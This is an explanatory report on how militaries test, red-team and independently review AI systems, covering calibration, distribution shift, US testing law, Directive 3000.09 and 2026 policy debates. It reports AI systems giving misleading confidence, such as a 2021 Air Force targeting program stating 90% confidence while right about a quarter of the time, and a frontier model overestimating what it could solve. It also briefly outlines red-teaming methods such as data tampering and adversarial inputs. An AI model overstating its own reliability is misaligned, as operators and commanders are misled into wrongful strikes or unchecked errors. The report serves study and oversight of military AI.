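# How militaries check whether their confidence in AI systems is justified: testing, red-teaming and independent review

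## What it means for a military's confidence in AI to match its reliability

Militaries use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in radar and satellite images, rank targets, draft plans and steer some weapons. Each use relies on a belief about how often the software is right, and that belief may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Militaries check it by testing their systems, having teams deliberately look for failures (red-teaming), and asking people outside the project to judge the evidence. Most of the public record on how well these checks work comes from the United States.

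A US Air Force test from 2021 shows why militaries need to check whether their confidence in AI systems is justified. Tucker (2021) reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, for the news site Defense One, from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The Air Force first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that searched at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. After the switch, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. Simpson found the program's high confidence more worrying than its low accuracy, and blamed the training data the Air Force had supplied.

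Both figures are round numbers from a talk, and Tucker's article doesn't give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers can't work out how much the change of angle alone reduced accuracy. The program was also an experiment, so its score doesn't measure the accuracy of the systems US forces use today. It is still a good example because it allows a direct comparison between a system's confidence and its accuracy.

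### Reliability, calibration and distribution shift

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds a stated period of time, but the conditions are the most important part of the definition. The Air Force program was much less reliable on the second sensor than on the first, so neither figure alone describes its reliability. To know whether the program is good enough, a buyer has to specify its operating conditions, which are the sensors, terrain, weather, targets and enemy behaviour it is meant to cope with.

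Calibration is the match between how confident a person or model is and how often they are right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object-detection software, gives the usual example of a calibrated detector, whose predictions scored at 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. The same standard applies to an analyst who says "I'm 80% sure".

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of how well language models judge their own answers, use a simple measure called the calibration gap. Take the stated confidence *p* for each answer, subtract *y* (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), and average over all *n* answers:

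G = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

This equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. The table shows the calculation for four imaginary images, with scores chosen so that the averages equal Simpson's figures.

| Image | Stated confidence (p) | Right? (y) | p − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
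| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0 | +0.85 |
| **Mean** | **0.90** | **0.25** | **+0.65** |

If the program had stated 0.25 for every image, its gap would have been zero, but three of its four answers would still have been wrong. A well-calibrated system can therefore be unreliable, though users can tell how unreliable from its stated confidence. The gap can also be small when a system is poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on hard images and underconfidence on easy ones cancel out. Squaring each difference before averaging prevents this and gives the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is 0.59 for the table, against 0.19 for the program that always states 0.25.

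Large gaps between confidence and reliability are still common in much newer systems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to pick open geometry problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. Across the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the model put its chance of success at 62% on average. It solved nine, or 10%. Mathematics is very different from targeting, and choosing problems by their high scores tends to select the overestimates. The scores were still informative, since the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, but only five of the other 70. Scores like these are useless as probabilities but still help in deciding what to look at first, and an overworked image analyst might use them that way.

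Users also cannot simply lower every confidence score, because a model may be underconfident. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on two of them.

The Air Force's problem in 2021 was distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) provides a close public parallel, using modern networks trained on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained only on images taken from 15 degrees above the horizontal recognised 88% of vehicles at that angle and 22% at 60 degrees. Averaged over many combinations of angles, accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Adding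 more training angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same.

Shaya also blanked the vehicle out of each picture, and the network still named the right one 63% of the time because it had learned to recognise the surrounding ground. Relying on the background reduced accuracy on unfamiliar ground, where the network scored 23%, or 31% with the background hidden. When most vehicles had training images at the test angle but a few had none closer than 45 degrees away, the network recognised only 9% of the test images of those few and mistook most of the rest for the other vehicles. This finding has the most obvious military relevance, because an army is likely to have the fewest images of enemy equipment. As Tucker points out, pictures of pedestrians are easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles.

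Shaya measured only accuracy, but other work shows that shift disturbs accuracy and confidence separately. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* reports that calibration often breaks under shift, leaving models either overconfident or underconfident. In a case described by *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), engineers repaired the confidence scores of a street-scene detector in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. More elaborate estimates of uncertainty can also fail under shift. At a US Army workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth described a popular method that puts a guaranteed error rate on any model's predictions. The guarantee holds only if the new data resemble the old, though Roth also presented a variant that tolerates some unexpected shifts.

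Measuring reliability depends on eventually finding out whether the system's answer was right. This is usually possible for an image label. It is harder for a plan, as Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data*, written for the US Army War College. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Assessments of an enemy's intentions pose the same problem. Measured reliability helps a commander least with such outputs, because there may be no known correct answer to compare them with.

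### Whose confidence can be wrong

A model's confidence score is one measure of confidence in a military AI system. The operator, the programme office that buys and manages the system, the commander who acts on its output, and the political leaders who authorise its use also each have some degree of confidence in it. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, treats trust among all these people, and among the public, as essential to adoption.

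Suppose the 2021 program had gone into service. The operator sees a box around a shape with "90%" beside it and, with little time and no second source, accepts it. (Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence automation bias.) The programme office has never seen that image. It knows the system from test reports, and if the testers used pictures from the old sensor, those reports may be accurate but don't show how well the system works with the new one. The Department of Defense warns test teams that a system with poor or unrepresentative training data can look effective when the test data are unrealistic too. The commander may see only a proposed target that an operator has approved, and the minister or secretary hears that the system passed its tests. At each step, some of the information needed to interpret the number is lost. The people involved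 may also be reassured by one another's agreement, although they are all relying on the same flawed data.

Users may also trust a system because they trust its developers. Balis and O'Neill found that British forces place high trust in their decision-support systems (software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a human to approve), partly because the few users know the developers. Such trust is weak evidence of reliability, and it fades as a system spreads to people who don't know its developers. Balis and O'Neill also describe a better approach, used by the French Army. Parachute regiments lost confidence when machines were introduced to pack their parachutes, and the army restored it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random. This tested the machine's work, if only on a small scale, and gave the supervisor a personal stake in the result.

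Some programme managers try to stop errors from spreading by giving AI narrow tasks. Luke Cropsey, of the Air Force office that oversees about 50 "battle network" programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that in narrow uses people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, and can check the machine's output against it. This method works least well on problems too large for anyone to have such an intuition, which is where the software would add most.

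A targeting error can start in the data rather than in the AI model. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Members of Congress asked whether the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, had picked the target. Some weeks later, Katie Livingstone relayed reports in Air Force Times that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school, and that former officials blamed outdated data maintained by humans. The Pentagon had not yet given an explanation. If the reports are right, the military misplaced its confidence in a database, and even a perfectly calibrated image classifier would not have prevented the strike.

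### What each kind of error costs

Overconfidence in a military AI system can get the wrong people killed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that its software had classified as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found several causes, including the misclassification. In planning, overconfidence can let errors go unnoticed. When the Air Force tried out AI planning aides in its DASH experiments, the software produced more options in less time, but some contained errors that an officer described to Breaking Defense (2025) as subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. It takes an expert to spot a mistake like that, and a staff that trusts the software has less reason to assign one to check its plans.

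Underconfidence leaves useful systems unused. Balis and O'Neill recount that NASA engineers made little use of the early Mars rovers' self-driving abilities because they worried about the consequences of failure, and that large teams micromanaged the vehicles instead. They warn that too little trust can be as risky as too much, and note that in missile defence a late response may be more dangerous than an occasional accident. Such losses are hard to count, and the public record probably understates them, because a wrongful strike brings an inquiry but nobody investigates the warning that a switched-off system would have given.

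Old test results can also lead to underconfidence. Livingstone's 2026 article for Air Force Times cites the 2021 Air Force test, now described as a result "in real conditions", alongside 2024 figures that put accuracy in identifying objects at about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Models have changed a great deal since then, so a reader who takes those numbers as current may well underestimate today's systems. But newer models may still have the same fault, given how a change of angle affected Shaya's networks in 2026, so someone has to test the version that is going into use.

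### Justified confidence and the checks that supply it

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, gave this aim its American name, "justified confidence". Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* said that government must develop and field AI with such confidence. The phrase comes from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence and calls for stronger grounds as dependence on a system grows. The commission noted that people trust machines too much or too little depending on the context, and warned that if systems routinely fail, leaders will not adopt them and operators will not use them. It set no threshold for how much confidence is enough, leaving the people using the machine to judge that in the circumstances they face.

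Militaries can justify their confidence in older equipment partly by its history. Heather Frase, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the National Academies workshop that radars have 80 years of small changes, testing and operator experience behind them, and that AI has almost nothing comparable. For AI, militaries have to produce the evidence by other means.

Developmental testing checks during design whether a system meets its technical specification. Engineers hold back part of their data, run the trained model on it and count the errors. The Department of Defense tells its test teams to start early and to use data that resembles the mission from the beginning. It also wants them to measure how much operators trust a system in different conditions and compare that trust with the system's actual performance, which in effect measures the operators' calibration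 gap.

In an operational test, ordinary military users try the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent data set that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include some that are unlike it. In 2021, such a set should have included near-vertical images of missiles. The manual left out generative AI, the kind that writes text and plans, until test procedures for it mature.

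Red-teaming is a search for failures by people who act as an adversary or a careless user. They may tamper with training data, build inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, or question it until it reveals sensitive information. For a missile detector, they might try decoys and camouflage. Red-teaming usually produces a list of ways to break the system. It doesn't produce an error rate, because the team looks for the worst cases and ignores the ordinary ones.

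Independent review is an assessment by people who did not build or buy the system and will not use it. They may run their own tests or only examine tests run by others. In the United States, the best-known reviewer is the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to judge tests independently. The Government Accountability Office audits the executive branch for Congress. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for more independent review, including audits and a review mechanism for the most sensitive or high-risk systems.

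Hardly anyone in the debate objects to justified confidence as a goal, but people disagree about how much checking it requires and when. One view is that independent testing should come before fielding. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for rigorous test methods as AI spreads through the force. Another view is that forces should field systems quickly and learn from use, because delay also causes casualties and no test range reproduces a war. Sceptics of both views reply that no amount of testing can assure some military uses. Much of the disagreement is about evidence: how far test results carry over to combat, what red-teaming fails to measure, whether operators catch the machine's errors, whether combat use supplies the evidence that tests lack, and how independent a reviewer has to be.

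## The case for independent testing before fielding

Supporters of independent testing want a military to find an AI system's failures on a test range before it uses the system in combat. They include the Pentagon's operational test office, a National Academies committee that studied Air Force testing, defence analysts at CNAS and elsewhere who want more testing capacity, and the senators who drafted rules for autonomous weapons in 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about "risks to U.S. servicemembers, allies, and partners" from rapidly rewriting the Pentagon's rules. He asked what would protect them if the new rules shortened testing or sped up fielding.

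The case for testing before fielding is stronger for AI because its errors can be harder to notice. A soldier knows when a rifle has jammed, but an operator using the Air Force's 2021 program would have seen a confidence of 90% beside answers that were mostly wrong. Every copy of a program also has the same flaws, so a fault that testers miss can appear throughout a force at once. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), calls it "a certainty" that models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data. Testers can't stage all of those conditions, but they can try the most likely ones before a crew depends on the model.

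### Why Congress created the test office

The M16 rifle shows what these supporters fear. In the mid-1960s, soldiers in Vietnam found that it jammed, sometimes during firefights, and a House subcommittee investigated in 1967. The Army had changed the cartridge propellant after the rifle was developed, which made the rifle fire faster and foul sooner. It had also sent the troops too few cleaning kits. New rifles kept passing their factory tests because the Army let the manufacturer run those tests with the old propellant. In today's terms this was distribution shift, since the tests used ammunition that the troops did not have.

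In 1970 a panel advising the Nixon administration on defence management called for more independent operational testing, and the Army and Air Force set up their own test agencies. Those agencies still answered to the service chiefs who wanted the equipment.

The Sergeant York was an Army anti-aircraft gun of the early 1980s. Its radar and computer were supposed to find aircraft, rank them and aim two 40-millimetre guns, an early version of what targeting software does today. The Army began buying it before operational tests had shown that it worked, even though the radar struggled to pick out helicopters hovering near trees. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, while the gun was going into production. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun after realistic trials in 1985, by which time the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

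A dispute over the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, led Congress to require live-fire testing as well. James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys carrying the fuel and ammunition they would carry in war. The Army resisted. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring testers to load vehicles for combat, explosives included, and fire an enemy's likely weapons at them before full production begins.

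These cases show how an organisation that wants a weapon can mislead itself. The Army preferred test conditions that were easier than combat for the M16 and the Bradley, and it committed the money for the Sergeant York before it had the test results. But people remember these cases because they went badly, so they can't show how often operational tests catch a serious fault or how many useful weapons the tests delay.

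The law gives the office's director power over information and timing, but no veto. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and the director reports directly to the defence secretary rather than through the officials who buy weapons. On major programmes, the operational test cannot begin until the director has approved the plan in writing. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in jobs they would also do in war. Afterwards the director tells the secretary and the defence committees of Congress whether the test was adequate and whether the results show that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

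A programme may build a small first batch, but the department can't decide to go into mass production until the committees have that report. Once they have it, the secretary may go ahead even if its findings are damning, so the director's influence depends on whether the secretary or Congress acts on bad findings. If the department sends a weapon to the field early, the director has to report to Congress on the evidence so far, but this doesn't stop the deployment.

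### An operational test, step by step

Suppose an army wants software that finds missile launchers in drone images, and engineers have already checked it against its specification. The operational test starts with a requirement that testers can score. For example, crews using the software might have to find 85% of launchers within ten minutes, with at most one false alarm an hour, in stated terrain and weather.

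The programme office then writes a master plan. According to the National Academies, the plan contains thresholds (the results the office must have), objectives (the results it hopes for), the criteria for judging them, and the decisions that depend on them. The office wants its system to pass and may be tempted to choose easy test conditions, so the director's power to reject an inadequate plan is important.

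Testers can't fly every combination of conditions many times over, so they use a statistical method called design of experiments to choose among them. The example below has four conditions with two settings each: a slanting or steep view, clear or hazy air, open or wooded ground, and bare or camouflaged launchers. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and testers use the method to choose half of them, the eight missions below.

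| Mission | View | Air | Ground | Launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slanting | Clear | Open | Bare |
| 2 | Steep | Clear | Open | Camouflaged |
| 3 | Slanting | Hazy | Open | Camouflaged |
| 4 | Steep | Hazy | Open | Bare |
| 5 | Slanting | Clear | Wooded | Camouflaged |
| 6 | Steep | Clear | Wooded | Bare |
| 7 | Slanting | Hazy | Wooded | Bare |
| 8 | Steep | Hazy | Wooded | Camouflaged |

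Four missions have a slanting view and four a steep one. Within each group of four, haze, woods and camouflage each appear in two missions. If the software does worse on the steep missions, those other conditions can't explain the difference, either singly or in pairs. But halving the number of missions means testers can't tell trouble with steep views in haze from trouble with camouflage in woods. The Air Force's 2021 comparison changed several conditions at once without such a design.

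The number of attempts also limits what a test can prove. If a system succeeds with probability *r* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *rⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that *r* is at least 0.90, testers need 29 successes in a row, because 0.90ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 29. To show that *r* is at least 0.99, they need 299. Field trials with crews and vehicles can seldom include that many attempts, so they can reveal that a system is poor much more easily than they can prove it is excellent.

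Ordinary soldiers then use the software, with only the training a normal unit would get. The developer's engineers stay away because they would know which settings to adjust and which outputs to distrust. An opposing force plays the enemy by moving and hiding the launchers, setting out decoys and jamming the drone's radio link. It can change its methods when it notices what works.

Instruments record where every launcher was, and the testers score each event against that record. They need to agree in advance how to score unclear cases, such as a launcher missed because the drone's camera had failed. Suppose 40 launchers appear. The software marks 34 of them (85%), but the crews using it report only 28 in time (70%) and miss the requirement. Testers may also run the missions with crews who don't have the software. If those crews find only 20 launchers, the software helps despite failing its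 test, and a commander who had dismissed it had too little confidence in it.

In the final report, testers judge whether crews could do the mission with the system, whether a normal unit could keep it working, and whether it would survive attack. Under the traditional Air Force process, an aircraft system that fails goes back to its engineers for more developmental testing. One that passes goes to an operational unit, though it may need several more years of development and testing to reach its full capability.

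### What Directive 3000.09 requires of autonomous weapons

The operational test office's powers cover major weapons of every kind. The Pentagon has a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the original, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The revised edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added a working group to support reviewers and clarified who does what. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the revision, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. The directive adds a layer of review for some weapons. As Lawfare points out, it doesn't ban any, although many people inside and outside the department believe it does.

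The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, however the department buys them and whether or not the operational test office oversees them. The testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or request instructions from an operator.

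For weapons that use AI, testers also have to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. In the directive, the Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It sets no pass mark, but makes senior officials responsible for setting minimum standards of risk and reliability.

Some autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the department's heads of policy and of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the legal position and the plans for testing. Before fielding, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research, and the three officials check that the tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, that its crews understand its limits and that someone will monitor it in service. The operational test office belongs to the working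 group that supports the officials but does not vote on approval. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved.

| Type of system | Testing duties | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon outside the exemptions below | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects such as missiles | Yes | No |
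| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment | Yes | No |
| Cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, and software that is not part of a weapon | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

The bottom row leaves out a large share of military AI. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve seems to fall outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon, though other Pentagon rules on testing AI still apply to it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors to a strike should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions but keeping their basic structure. Cyber tools have been outside the directive since 2012. Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's report *Pentagon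 updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the department saw no need to include them because other policies govern them.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's testing requirements, so a weapon that skips the review should still be tested.

Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the department had granted waivers. In 2023 officials declined to say which weapons they had reviewed or would review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Official statements can also make the policy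 sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it allows weapons that, once someone has switched them on, pick and attack targets without further human action.

### The revision of 2026 and the Senate's draft rules

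On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. The order is part of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for "rigorous" testing. Horowitz, who had left government by then, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. The site added that the safeguards would depend heavily on the new directive's wording.

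As of early December, there is no clear public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update, so any changes are not publicly known. The department may still have met its deadline. The Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 editions, but it has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

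A law would be harder to weaken than a directive, which is easy to change because the department that has to obey it also writes it. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The rules largely followed a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

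The senators' draft would write the existing senior review into law and specify criteria for testing. It would make the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, responsible for ensuring that these systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The 2023 directive uses almost the same words but gives this duty to the whole department. The draft would also require systems to keep records of how they select targets, and it would create a repository for incident reports. The same text urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

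The rules had not become law by 8 December. That day, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the committee's draft and the bill the House had passed in July. Their announcement doesn't mention AI. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate each released a version that day.

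In the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the part on research and testing has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, access to that office's annual reports, regional test hubs, a repository for testing, and an alternative route through testing for selected programmes. Analysts who want more test capacity would welcome the hubs. How the alternative route would affect independent testing depends on which programmes qualify and what evidence they must still supply. This part of the bill has no section setting general rules for autonomous weapons, but defence bills often place such rules elsewhere, so their absence here doesn't show whether the negotiators dropped them.

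### Software that changes every month

The Pentagon designed its tests around aircraft, guns and vehicles, which change slowly, but a developer can retrain an AI model every month. If a test takes six months from plan to report, the report may describe a version no longer in use. The director's main legal power, holding up mass production, also works poorly for software. It gives the director influence over a tank programme, which has to build its vehicles one by one, but anyone can copy finished software to a thousand units in an afternoon.

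Supporters of testing concede much of this. The National Academies committee wrote that the old process, with its clear line between developmental and operational tests, had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years, but that it was not designed for AI and fails when applied to it. The committee proposed testing more often. Developers would build tests into every stage of development and keep testing after fielding. Equipment in service would record its sensor data and what the model did. When performance fell, engineers would retrain the model on the new data, then test it on both the old conditions and the new ones. The old conditions matter because a model that learns to recognise launchers in snow may get worse at finding them in sand.

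Makers of self-driving cars already work in a similar way. Some of their systems save the moments when the software and the human driver disagree, which gives engineers a manageable set of likely errors to study. Engineers can also simulate scenes that are rare or would be dangerous to stage.

The 2023 directive takes a similar approach. After the first operational test, testers must check that further changes to a weapon haven't weakened critical safety features, using automated tools wherever feasible. New "operating states" need extra tests, and some changes may require a new operational test of the whole system. This saves time, because testers don't have to bring back the crews and the opposing force for every small update. But it is hard to decide which updates are small. A weapon's software may have separate states for searching and tracking, for example, and testers can see when engineers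 add another. But retraining a neural network can change its outputs in many situations without adding a state.

Continuous testing also needs equipment and people that the Air Force did not have in 2023. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. For example, the Air Force had added Project Maven to a larger intelligence system already in use, outside the usual process for buying and testing equipment. "We are not classically trained to do this," one speaker told the committee. Commercial tools for updating models are often designed for a fast, constant data link, which forward bases may lose in a war. Some units would therefore have to retrain and retest models themselves.

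The Air Force may have improved since then, but in June 2026 the government still had no agreed method for testing AI. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard ways of testing AI for national security, and called for plans for a dedicated AI test range. Until such methods and ranges exist, requiring every update to pass an independent test would keep some units on older software while they wait, and that software may have known faults.

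## The case for fielding quickly and learning from use

Supporters of fast fielding think waiting for tested software is often more dangerous than using software with faults. They include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, and former officials who blame slow procurement for equipment that soldiers never used. Few of them want to abolish testing, but they would do less of it before release and more afterwards, with ordinary units supplying the results.

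Their first argument is that delay also gets people killed, because a tool that is still on a test range can't warn a crew of a missile. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Pentagon expects its major weapons to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) that the average had passed 12 years by July 2026, and that officials had left some known delays out of their schedules.

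An army that fields an imperfect tool and improves it every month may overtake a rival that waits for a better version.

Supporters can cite DOT&E, the operational test office, which has often observed that its tests find faults engineers should have found earlier. It attributes this to real users facing realistic missions and threats for the first time. If that experience reveals so much, it makes sense to arrange it in the first month of a project. Yet GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that the organisations that operate the Navy's ships are not consistently represented in test planning.

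Software is also easier to repair than a gun, because one correction can fix every copy.

A simple sum shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a warning tool would save *s* lives a month and a test would take *m* months, so that waiting costs *s × m* lives. If the test has a probability *q* of catching a fault that would otherwise kill *F* people, it saves *q × F* lives on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if

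q × F > s × m

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI tool would save two lives a month and that testing it would take six months. Waiting would then mean 12 deaths the tool could have prevented, so the test is worth the delay only if it has more than a 30% chance of catching a fault that would kill 40 people. Supporters of fast fielding think the tool would save more lives each month than cautious officials admit, and that early users would notice the fault before it killed 40. Supporters of testing first doubt that users would notice. Nobody knows these numbers before fielding, and the calculation counts all deaths equally, although delaying a warning tool mostly endangers an army's own soldiers and a faulty targeting tool may kill civilians.

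### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In the six-page memorandum, he told the whole Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word or estimate either risk.

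The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to fast fielding, along with rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. Hegseth ordered the research chief to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to senior officials for a quick decision. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Michael said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

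The board cannot waive an act of Congress, so it can't cancel the operational test of a major weapon or the report that the test office's director must send to Congress before mass production. But much of the testing of AI rests on the department's own rules, such as the 2024 manual that requires a set of test data the developers never see. The strategy's wording would let the board waive that requirement to speed up a project. The board might also be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, although the directive reserves waivers of its senior review for the deputy secretary. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may never learn which tests it has dropped.

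Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, to get new models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". The reasoning is that new models are better than old ones, so a unit that keeps last year's model while testers examine its replacement will make avoidable errors. This is true when the new model is better at the unit's own task. To check that within 30 days, testers would need most of their tests automated and ready before the model comes out. The strategy doesn't describe such tests or explain what happens if a model fails them.

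Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the 30-day target could defeat its own purpose, because operators will learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out how it fails. They call the removal of the old barriers "long overdue". But they say that when the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight on 1 May, it did not add evaluation staff or equipment to match.

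The department's experience with GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, suggests that the 30-day target will be hard to meet. The portal opened in December 2025, but the Pentagon didn't announce the addition of Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini until 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the step as "long-anticipated". Adding a supplier is a bigger job than updating a model already in use, so the wait doesn't prove that the department missed its target.

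### The pace-setting projects and their missed deadline

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how to work faster.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, help to manage battles, from campaign plans to strikes |
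| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation with AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterring enemies by changing pressure on them instead of relying on fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial frontier models for three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress monthly. The CDAO measures how fast the projects deploy software, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. Usage and mission effect will largely decide which AI efforts get money in future. But usage measures users' confidence in a tool, and an office may use an unreliable tool heavily because it trusts it too much. A measure of mission effect that counted errors would expose this problem, but Hegseth left the CDAO to design the measure.

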